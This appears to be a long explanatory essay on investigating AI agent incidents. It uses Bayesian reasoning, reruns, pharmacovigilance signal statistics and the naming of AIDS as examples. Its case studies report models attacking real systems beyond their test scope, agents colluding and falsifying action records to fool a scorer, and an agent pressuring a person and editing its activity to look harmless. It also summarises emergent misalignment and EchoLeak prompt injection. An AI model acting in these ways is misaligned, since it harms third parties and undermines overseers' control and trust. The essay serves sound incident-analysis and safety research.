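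Suppose a company tests whether a model can break into computers, and the model reaches a real system outside the test environment, which was meant to be sealed off. The company may have misconfigured the environment, and the model may also tend to take steps its instructions don't allow. Such a tendency is a pattern of behaviour over many runs and implies nothing about what the model thinks or feels.

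Suppose the probability of a misconfigured environment is 0.10, the probability that the model has the disposition is 0.20, and the two are independent. Among 1,000 such tests, on average 100 have a misconfigured environment, 200 have a model with the disposition, and 20 have both.

If either cause always produces a breach, 280 of the tests end in one. The model is disposed to exceed its task in 200 of those, so a breach raises the probability of the disposition from 20% to 71%. If investigators then find that the environment was misconfigured, the test must be one of the 100 misconfigured ones. The model has the disposition in only 20 of those, so the probability returns to 20%. This effect is called explaining away. The misconfiguration fully accounts for the breach, so the breach no longer gives any reason to suspect the model beyond the original 20%.

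If a breach requires both the disposition and the misconfiguration, only 20 tests end in a breach, and the model has the disposition in all 20. The probability of the disposition given a breach is therefore 100%, and finding the misconfiguration doesn't lower it.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The table's middle columns give the chance of a breach under each combination of causes, and the last two give the probability that the model is disposed to exceed its task.

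| How the causes combine | Neither | Misconfiguration only | Disposition only | Both | Disposition, after the breach | Disposition, after the misconfiguration is also known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 20% |
| Either may be enough | 0% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 60% | 43% |
| Each multiplies the risk | 1% | 10% | 8% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| It nearly always takes both | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 73% | 96% |
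| It always takes both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Finding the misconfiguration can therefore lower the probability of the disposition, leave it alone or even raise it. Once the misconfiguration is known, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives:

posterior odds of disposition = prior odds × (breach rate of disposed models in that environment ÷ breach rate of other models in that environment)

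In the second row, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by the ratio of 3 (90 ÷ 30) gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. A developer who blames the environment therefore needs to show that a well-behaved model would have done much the same there.

The same effect can mislead people who study collections of incidents. If either cause alone is enough for a breach, then in a database of the 280 breaches, the model would be disposed in 20% of the cases with a misconfigured environment and in 100% of the others. Misconfigured environments would seem to go with better-behaved models, although configuration and disposition are unrelated in the full set of 1,000 tests.

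### Tests that separate the causes

Investigators can find out how two causes combined by changing one at a time. Suppose the test environment was misconfigured and they also suspect the model. They can rerun the test with the configuration fixed, then restore the original configuration and substitute a model known to stay within its instructions.

| What produced the breach | Configuration fixed, same model | Same configuration, other model |
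|---|---|---|
| The misconfiguration alone | No breach | Breach |
| The disposition alone | Breach | No breach |
| The two together | No breach | No breach |
| Either, without the other | Breach | Breach |

In the last row, neither change seems to make a difference on its own, so an investigator could wrongly rule out both causes. A third rerun with both changes would end the breaches and reveal the mistake.

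One rerun of each kind is rarely enough. If a model commits a breach in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will produce none, and it takes about 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. A substitute model from the same developer may also have learned the same habits as the original. If it commits a breach too, investigators will attribute the incident entirely to the environment, even if those habits contributed.

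Unlike reruns, logs show the order of events in the original incident, including whether the model had already found evidence that its target was real when it took the next step. They may also contain the model's written reasoning, which is useful but not always reliable.

### The evidence an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a framework for this work, based on methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. It treats an incident as the end of a chain with three kinds of cause:

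- System factors come from the agent's design and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page with hostile text.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. They are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds.

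One incident can have several kinds of cause. In the missing-files case, the mistyped path would be an error in carrying out an action, and the excessive permission would be a contextual factor. If the scaffolding should have asked the user to confirm the deletion but didn't, that would be a system factor.

The framework also links each kind of cause to the evidence that can help identify it. Activity logs should contain a timestamped record of everything the model received and produced, including its written reasoning. System records should include the exact version, recent changes and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can recreate the run. Tool records should cover permissions, errors and the state of each tool before and after the incident. Reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause, but a list of recent changes helps only with system factors,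 and a user's prompt helps only with contextual ones. If a developer releases only the list of changes, outsiders therefore have little chance of learning what the agent misunderstood.

The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information was enough to identify the hostile email and the failure to filter it. Copilot might have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These errors call for different training, but the public information was not enough to determine which one had occurred.

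The framework for agents has no group for poor supervision or the organisation's practices, an omission that matters for the cases below. The aviation scheme that the paper cites as an example includes both. If a company runs a test without monitoring it, or staff see a warning and do not pass it on, an investigator has to add that cause separately. The paper says that its list is incomplete.

### Three faults behind complaints of worse answers

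In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first had difficulty distinguishing these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three separate faults.

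The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

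The second fault, a misconfiguration introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third began at about the same time, when a change to the code that selects each word exposed a defect in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. A workaround had hidden that defect since December 2024, but the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

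Each of the three faults could produce a bad answer on its own. But the third occurred only with both the compiler defect and the removal of the workaround, and the first became widespread only after the change in traffic. Fixing only one of the three would have left many users complaining, which could easily have convinced the engineers that they had fixed the wrong thing.

Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, so investigating it could change the result.

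It remains uncertain which models the compiler fault affected. Anthropic confirmed that it affected the model Haiku 3.5, but for Opus 3 it relied on complaints that were compatible with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), stated on 12 September that an issue, apparently this one, had affected Opus 3. The postmortem five days later said only that it could have, which fits the evidence better. Reversing the change on Sonnet 4 was sensible, but it meant that Anthropic could no longer learn from live traffic whether that model had two faults or three.

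### Breaches during misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports such access in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Four of the six involved the same organisation. In each test, the model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open.

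Reports soon gave the case conflicting labels. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) described it as an escape. The OECD's automated monitor attributed the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments (*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intend. If Anthropic's account is right, "broke out" is the wrong description, because the models used a connection that was already open.

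The misconfiguration was a necessary cause, since no model could have reached a real system without the connection. All three models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them. Because they all made this initial mistake, it gives little reason to think that any one of them was unusually inclined to exceed its task.

They differed in what they did once there were signs that the targets were real:

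- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, in all four of its runs, and continued each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and went on to release harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.
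- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had gained access.

The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 could reach a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the company was part of the challenge. But Anthropic mentions this assumption in only two of the four runs it describes, so the other two still need an explanation.

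Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming the test environment instead of its product, but it published the evidence against its models. It also judged that Mythos 5 had gone too far and needed more training, whatever the model believed about its environment.

The comparison between models is also weak evidence. Anthropic said that newer models may respond better, but cautioned that this was not a controlled experiment. Each model faced a different scenario, so the research model may have stopped because its clues were clearer. The comparison also includes only runs that ended in a breach, so a run in which Opus 4.7 noticed a real system and left it alone would not appear among the six.

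A fairer test would run all three models through all three scenarios many times, using copies of the real systems. Investigators could then repeat the runs with a prompt that states which systems are off limits. Anthropic thinks such a prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When it disclosed the breaches, the company was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The plan included access to all the transcripts and some ability to run the models, which would make such a test possible.

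### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced this as a "security incident during model evaluation". A week later, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. By late August, OpenAI had concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop.

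Much of the evidence for the broader label came from the agents' own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR, with help from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

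About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their instructions allowed only one approach to each task and warned that any other would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because it might help their shared effort to fool the automated scorer. Unlike the Anthropic models in their early steps, these agents had not simply mistaken a real target for a simulated one.

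The two main accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their reading seems better supported, because OpenAI also reports that most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating and expected the scorer to reject it. The scorer did not actually check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores.

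#### How the causes combined

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. Its shorter account adds missing safeguards, flaws in the test environment and a slow response to warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how significant the messages were.

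The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. But difficult tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort used the board more often. These figures alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the tasks being impossible and how much from the runs being longer.

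It is also unclear how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets could not be beaten in the intended way, but OpenAI's unsolved tasks make up only 22%. Models may have cheated on some of the impossible tasks, which the scorer would then have counted as solved.

OpenAI ran a version of the rerun with a fixed configuration. It built a new test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the instructions and software that customers' models use. This is good evidence that the setting mattered, but OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary. It also names ChatGPT's software in one passage and the software of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in another.

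The result doesn't rule out the model as a cause. If a breach requires both a permissive setting and a model disposed to commit one, fixing the setting will prevent nearly all breaches without changing the model's disposition. Separating the two causes would also require testing other models in the original setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the internal research model made up most or all of the rest. Sol's share would suggest that it was less inclined to join than the internal model only if Sol made up more than 5% of the agents that had the opportunity.

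Agents also behaved differently in the same setting. Some declined to join the attack and described it as clearly unethical. Another hesitated over causing unauthorised harm, then proceeded when a fellow agent posted its approval. The disposition is therefore better described as a rate than as a trait a model has or lacks.

Calling the combination of causes rare could lead readers to underestimate the risk. If the conditions coincide in 1 run in 10,000, a company that launches 20,000 independent runs has an 86% chance of at least one case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and they were not independent, because one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others.

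#### What remains unknown

The usual tests were especially hard to apply here. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model that drove the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rerun it. They estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

They also had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

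The largest gap is in explaining where the behaviour came from. OpenAI found that models increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. This makes training a likely cause, but determining the cause was outside the scope of the independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months.

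### The dispute over motives

Some researchers think people read too much into incidents like these. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the systems did what people had asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues in the same article that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when these seemed useful. He thinks the problem is hard to fix because it appears in models from several developers, all with strong financial reasons to prevent it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) similarly reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

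Mitchell's description fits the first stage of the Anthropic breaches, when the models attacked what they took to be the assigned target. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident well, because the instructions ruled out the methods the agents used. But her point about human decisions holds even if the models were disposed to go beyond their tasks. When a breach requires both that disposition and a flawed environment, people can prevent it by fixing the environment.

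A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in the same article, gives Hobbhahn some support. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. But agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. "Misconfiguration" is also a poor label for the behavior of one agent, running on Mythos 5, which invented online identities and pressed a real person to approve harmful code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

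Hobbhahn's argument based on the involvement of several developers is less convincing. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so five of the seven models took none. The cases from different companies also came from security tests, in which models had instructions to attack something and often lacked their normal safeguards. Similar conditions could produce similar behaviour in models that would differ elsewhere. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that people have grouped together quite different failures. In his view, the common factor was a lack of monitoring.

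The dispute is partly about what a motive is. Logs and reruns cannot settle whether an agent "wanted to deceive" if that is a claim about its inner experience. A claim about behaviour is easier to check. Both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and that the agents' written reasoning about this concerned the automated scorer and showed little or no sign that they were trying to fool people. "Tried to falsify records to mislead an automated scorer" is therefore a better label than "deceptive", which doesn't specify the target and could suggest a plot against the agent's developers.

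Database maintainers can record such findings without choosing between the environment and the model as the cause. The Agent Incident Registry's debatable records show how often readers disagree about an AI system's role, and with a single cause field they have to pick one answer. For the Opus 4.7 runs, separate entries might read: "Open internet connection: established, necessary for the breach. Prompt wrongly ruling out internet access: established, effect untested. Model continued after recognising a real target: established from its written reasoning, explanation incomplete."

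## When unexplained reports justify a new category

A database can record only the causes on its list. Reports that fit none of them accumulate, and occasionally several turn out to share a cause that nobody has named. One odd report rarely justifies a new category, but a group of similar reports may if it is larger than expected and people can define it clearly enough to recognise the next case.

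Suppose the coding agent's developer has received 300 reports of all kinds about one version of its model. In 12 of them, the agent told users that their files were intact when the files were gone. The 10,000 reports about all other versions include 40 such complaints. The 12 could be a coincidence, a familiar fault or something that needs its own category.

### Keeping the text and grouping the cases

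The developer should keep the original text of every report, because nobody knows yet which details will matter. If a coder records only "ordinary error, damage to property" in January, nobody can check in June whether the user had mentioned running two copies of the agent. Fixed fields are easy to count, but they cover only the questions someone thought of in advance. Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between free text and fixed fields as an open problem.

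Researchers who study drug side effects have the same difficulty. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) calls the written account of a case essential because it can reveal the patient's medical history and the order of events. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves these accounts out of its public data to protect patients' privacy, so researchers may have to request them under freedom of information law.

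Next, the developer groups reports by what users observed, regardless of the cause they suspected. "It lied about my files" and "it got confused about my files" can describe the same event. A usable definition might be "The agent stated that named files were present when they were absent." Two coders could apply this without knowing the cause.

### Testing whether the group is unusual

Drug regulators often know how many people reported a symptom after taking a drug, but not how many took it without trouble. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) doesn't require the second number because it compares reports with other reports. Regulators use it to find patterns across many cases, whereas the World Health Organization's grades assess whether a drug harmed one patient.

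| | Reports with the symptom | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model version | A = 12 | B = 288 | 300 |
| All other versions | C = 40 | D = 9,960 | 10,000 |

PRR = [A ÷ (A + B)] ÷ [C ÷ (C + D)]

The symptom appears in 4% of the reports about this version, ten times the 0.4% rate for other versions. At the lower rate, 300 reports would have included about one such complaint.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set the customary minimum for a signal, meaning a pattern worth investigating. It requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the symptom and the version were unrelated:

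chi-squared = (AD − BC)² × (A + B + C + D) ÷ [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

A value of 4 or more would arise by chance a little less than one time in 20. Here it is about 75.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, also offers a test based on a 95% confidence interval. There must be at least three cases, and the interval's lower limit must be at least 1. The limits come from dividing and multiplying the PRR by e raised to the power 1.96s, where:

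s = √[1/A + 1/C − 1/(A + B) − 1/(C + D)]

For the missing files, s is 0.32 and the interval runs from about 5 to 19. The agency warns that no threshold is a gold standard, because a low one produces too many false alarms and a high one misses real problems.

Most signals that pass these tests are not new. Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 recently marketed drugs in the UK and found 481 signals, of which 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation. The developer should therefore first compare the 12 reports with its list of known faults. It should also check what customers use this version for, because a version that people use mainly to tidy folders will attract more complaints about missing files even if it handles files no worse than the others.

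#### What the ratio leaves out

The PRR does not measure risk. Suppose the developer halves every other kind of complaint about the version, while the false statements about files continue as before. The symptom then appears in 12 of 156 reports, and the ratio rises from 10 to 19 even though the product has improved.

The comparison group also matters. If the developer compares its coding agent with chatbots that cannot delete files, complaints about deletion will look disproportionate, as they would for any coding agent. Comparing it only with other coding agents removes that effect but also hides any fault they all share. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. Many of these drugs harm the heart, so comparing a new one only with the others can hide its own heart risk. They recommend comparing against the whole database first and using narrower comparisons as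 a check.

Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Checking 50 model versions for 20 symptoms means calculating 1,000 ratios. Even if no version were unusual, the lower limit of the interval would exceed 1 for about 25 of them, although the three-case minimum would remove some. Defining the symptom from the first reports and counting it only in later ones is safer. Otherwise, the reports that suggested the group also count as evidence for it, which is the objection raised earlier to hypotheses invented after the fact.

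#### Publicity, duplicates and masking

The table shows how the ratio of 10 could change under different assumptions about the reports.

| Situation | This version | Other versions | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as received | 12 of 300 | 40 of 10,000 | 10 |
| Only reports from before a widely shared post about the symptom | 2 of 200 | 40 of 10,000 | 2.5 |
| The 12 reports describe only 4 events | 4 of 292 | 40 of 10,000 | 3.4 |
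| Publicity about a different fault brings 2,700 more reports about this version | 12 of 3,000 | 40 of 10,000 | 1.0 |
| A bug in another version brings 360 more reports of the symptom | 12 of 300 | 400 of 10,360 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the signal fails because two cases are too few. People who read the post may have reported old problems they would otherwise have ignored. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio before and after the publicity to detect this, though they note that recent studies have found that publicity matters less than researchers once thought. That finding comes from drug reports, many written by health professionals, and may not extend to AI reports on social media, where a single story can produce many posts, as in the scheming study.

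A signal can survive the removal of duplicates. With 4 events instead of 12, the ratio is still above 2 and chi-squared is about 6, though with only 2 events the signal would fail. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* that duplicates arise when two people report the same case, one person reports it to several organisations, or staff fail to connect a follow-up with the first report. They also warn that very similar reports can describe different cases, especially after a vaccination campaign among people of similar age. Users of one model version may likewise send nearly identical complaints about separate events, and merging these would erase the cluster the developer is looking for.

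The last two rows show masking, in which other reports hide a real signal. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a version is safe. The developer can check for masking by removing reports of the publicised fault, or reports from the version with the known bug, and recalculating the ratio.

### How AIDS was recognised and named

In 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) was the only distributor of pentamidine, a drug for a rare pneumonia that usually affected people with known immune deficiencies. In April, Sandy Ford, a technician who handled requests for the drug, noticed unusual orders for young men and told her supervisor. In June, the CDC's weekly bulletin described five cases of this pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*, credit the speed of that report to Michael Gottlieb and other local doctors, who worked with a CDC officer. The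 first peer-reviewed article appeared four months later.

Harold Jaffe, then at the CDC, recalled in an interview that the agency asked its drug service to review earlier requests for pentamidine. The review found a few more patients with no obvious cause of immune deficiency. Demand was normally so low that even a few requests stood out. An AI developer could watch for similar signs, such as a sudden rise in requests to restore deleted folders, to find some losses that nobody had reported as AI failures.

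The CDC formed a team that June to look for risk factors and write a case definition. Within 18 months, its epidemiologists had identified all the major risk factors, before anyone had isolated the virus. They could count cases and advise people how to avoid the disease without knowing its cause.

The CDC first called AIDS "Kaposi's sarcoma and opportunistic infections in previously healthy persons". This label was awkward but accurate. Kaposi's sarcoma is a cancer, and opportunistic infections take hold when the immune system is weak. Some doctors and journalists instead used "gay-related immune deficiency", or GRID, which made a characteristic of the first patients part of the explanation. *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* (MMWR, 1982) reported that gay and bisexual men made up 75% of cases by September 1982. The other quarter included people who injected drugs and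 people with haemophilia. A doctor who took the name GRID literally had less reason to suspect the disease in these patients. Any cases missed for this reason would have made the name seem more accurate than it was.

The name "acquired immune deficiency syndrome" committed doctors to much less. It meant that patients had not inherited the deficiency and that certain illnesses tended to accompany it.

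A descriptive label can still be too narrow. Of the 593 cases reported to the CDC by mid-September 1982, 51% had the pneumonia without the cancer, 30% had the cancer without the pneumonia, and 7% had both. A definition that required the pneumonia would have missed about 42% of the cases. The actual definition had an age limit of 60, which excluded a haemophilia patient in the bulletin who had the pneumonia.

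For the 12 reports, "files reported intact after deletion" is a better provisional label than "deceptive deletion". Coders looking for deception would tend to include reports where the agent sounded evasive and leave out those where it sounded muddled. Nearly all cases of "deceptive deletion" would then look deceptive because the coders had selected them that way. The provisional label should also be easy to widen. If users start reporting that the agent described deleted database records as intact, the reference to files may turn out to be as arbitrary as the age limit.

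### From a provisional label to a cause

Once they have a definition, engineers can look for what the cases have in common. Suppose the logs show that two copies of the agent were running in 9 of the 12. To interpret that figure, the engineers need to check the version's other 288 reports. If two copies were also running in three quarters of those, the finding would reflect how customers use the product. If two copies were running in only a tenth, interference between copies would be a serious candidate for the cause. The engineers could then run test projects with one copy and with two to see whether the false statements stop when only one is running.

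The other three cases may have different causes. Perhaps two involved an out-of-date folder listing, which makes them ordinary errors, and the third has no usable log, so its cause is undetermined. All 12 keep the descriptive label because it still describes them, but only 9 go into the new cause category. Storing symptoms and causes in separate fields makes this possible.

If the engineers find no cause, the descriptive label can remain for years, with "undetermined" in the cause field. If they find one, they should write a definition that excludes neighbouring categories, subtract the new cause's base rate from that of "something else", and search old records for cases that meet the definition.

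### Emergent misalignment

A recent example began with a laboratory experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model practically never did.

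The researchers used comparison models to test whether an existing category fit. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, so the insecure code alone could not explain the change. The closest familiar category was the jailbroken model, which no longer tends to refuse harmful requests. But the model trained on insecure code refused such requests far more often than a jailbroken one did, which was a good reason to give it a different name.

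"Emergent misalignment" describes broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training, without specifying how the training causes it. A name that mentioned insecure code would have proved too narrow, as GRID did, because within months Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same pattern with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

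Later work found part of the mechanism. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied the harmful answers. Removing it also reduced harmful answers in versions of the model trained on different data. OpenAI researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it increased harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

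Anthropic researchers extended the label in November 2025 to a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks during training. The model also tried to sabotage safety research and appeared to pretend to be aligned. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As in the experiment with the security class, what the model learned depended on both the behaviour and what the context implied about it.

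These similarities suggest that the label still covers a family of related effects, but it is less certain that they all have the same mechanism. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of the same base model, so the shared direction they found may not carry over to unrelated models. The studies also use different tests, and what leads an agent to sabotage code may differ from what leads a chatbot to make hostile remarks. Keeping the name as a broad heading, with subdivisions for the type of training, would group the related effects without assuming a single mechanism.

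The label "emergent misalignment" is hard to apply to incident reports because it depends on a model's training history. A screenshot of a chatbot praising a dictator could come from a joke, a role-play, a jailbreak or emergent misalignment. A coder can record "harmful answer to an unrelated question" immediately, but must leave the cause undetermined until the developer examines the model.

### Automated help

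Programs can search for new groups among more reports than people could read. Open-set recognition, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised in 2013, builds the novelty rejection described earlier into the classifier, so that it can reject an input that resembles none of its known categories. For text, a common method turns each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program averages the embeddings in each known category and rejects any report that is too far from all of the averages.

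A classifier can label familiar cases accurately and still miss many unfamiliar ones. Stefan Larson and colleagues showed this in 2019 with requests to a digital assistant. The classifier that was most accurate on familiar requests labelled about 97% of them correctly but recognised only about 40% of requests that fell outside its 150 categories. Newer methods do better, but a developer still needs to measure both rates on its own reports.

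Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports have a new cause. If the program leaves 60% of these and 5% of the rest unlabelled, the unlabelled reports will include 24 new cases and 48 familiar ones. The program will give the other 16 new cases familiar labels, and nobody will look at them again unless someone checks a random sample of the labelled reports.

In category discovery, the next stage, a program sorts unlabelled cases into clusters that may correspond to new categories. Sagar Vaze and colleagues proposed a generalised version for images in 2022, in which the unlabelled cases include both familiar and new kinds. The program learns from labelled examples which differences matter. Without those examples, it might put lost photographs in one cluster and lost code in another, even if both losses had the same cause.

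Anthropic reported in December 2024 that Clio, its system for clustering conversations with Claude, recovered the topics of artificial test conversations with 94% accuracy. A system that identifies topics this accurately may still be poor at identifying causes, because a conversation's words usually reveal its topic, while a complaint may contain no clue to its cause.

Even deciding whether two reports describe the same case is difficult. To do this, Barrett and colleagues' 2026 program for the World Health Organization's database of side effects compares structured fields and dates found in the text.

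| Reports | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |
| Other drugs | 54% | 40–86% |

The new program is a clear improvement on an earlier method, which had a precision of 41% and a recall of 24% to 53%. But 46 of every 100 pairs of drug reports the new program matches are not duplicates. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* finds that true duplicates in the FDA's database often disagree on important details, which helps explain why the task is hard. It concludes that removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better for statistical tests than leaving them all in. People who run an incident database can follow that advice without deleting any reports by linking suspected duplicates and calculating the PRR with and without them.

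### A taxonomy extended from news articles

Language models can also propose the categories. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to extend MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks. Their categories describe how people responded to incidents, but the same procedure would also work for causes.

The researchers started with 9,705 news articles from three incident databases. The model found about 6,900 that mentioned a response, such as withdrawing a product, and listed the responses in each. It then drafted a separate taxonomy for each batch of up to 2,000 incidents. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's existing list by hand, then grouped and named the subcategories that did not match. This added nine subcategories to the original 23. Seven of the nine formed four new categories: corrective and restrictive actions; legal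 and regulatory actions; financial and market controls; and avoidance and denial.

GPT-5-mini then gave each article up to five labels from the extended list. Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) fell under the new subcategories. The paper's figure of 67% is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones.

The new categories clearly describe something common in the news. But the 40% does not show how much the old taxonomy would have left in "other", because the researchers did not report how they would have labelled the same articles using only the old list. An article with one of the new labels may also have several old ones. The researchers also counted articles rather than incidents, so a heavily covered incident can contribute many labels.

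Much of the growth probably reflects a change of scope. MIT's researchers built the original taxonomy from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks, most of which concern how organisations should manage risk. News articles describe what happened after something went wrong, including lawsuits, fines and denials. "Avoidance and denial" covers companies that reject responsibility, which does nothing to reduce the harm. Popchanovska and colleagues include it as a strategy for limiting liability. Recording it is useful, but a reader who counts it as mitigation will overestimate how often companies fixed the problem.

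The labels' accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers checked 300 random articles by hand and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied, but they give no final error rate. The share of labels in each category varied by only 1% to 3% between versions of the instructions, so the results were stable, but the model could have made the same mistake under every version.

### The cost of changing a scheme

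A scheme that never changes gradually stops being informative. The pre-transformer scheme that Sidhu and colleagues imagine would produce comparable figures from year to year, but with most incidents under "other", readers would learn almost nothing about current systems. Constant revision, however, makes counts hard to compare over time. If the meaning of "ordinary error" changes slightly every few months, nobody can tell whether a fall in its count reflects better software or a narrower definition.

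The category "wrong permissions" is likely to outlast "transformer", because it could apply to almost any software that acts on a user's behalf, while transformers may be replaced. A scheme of causes should therefore avoid naming particular technologies where it can, and record them in a separate field that editors can update freely.

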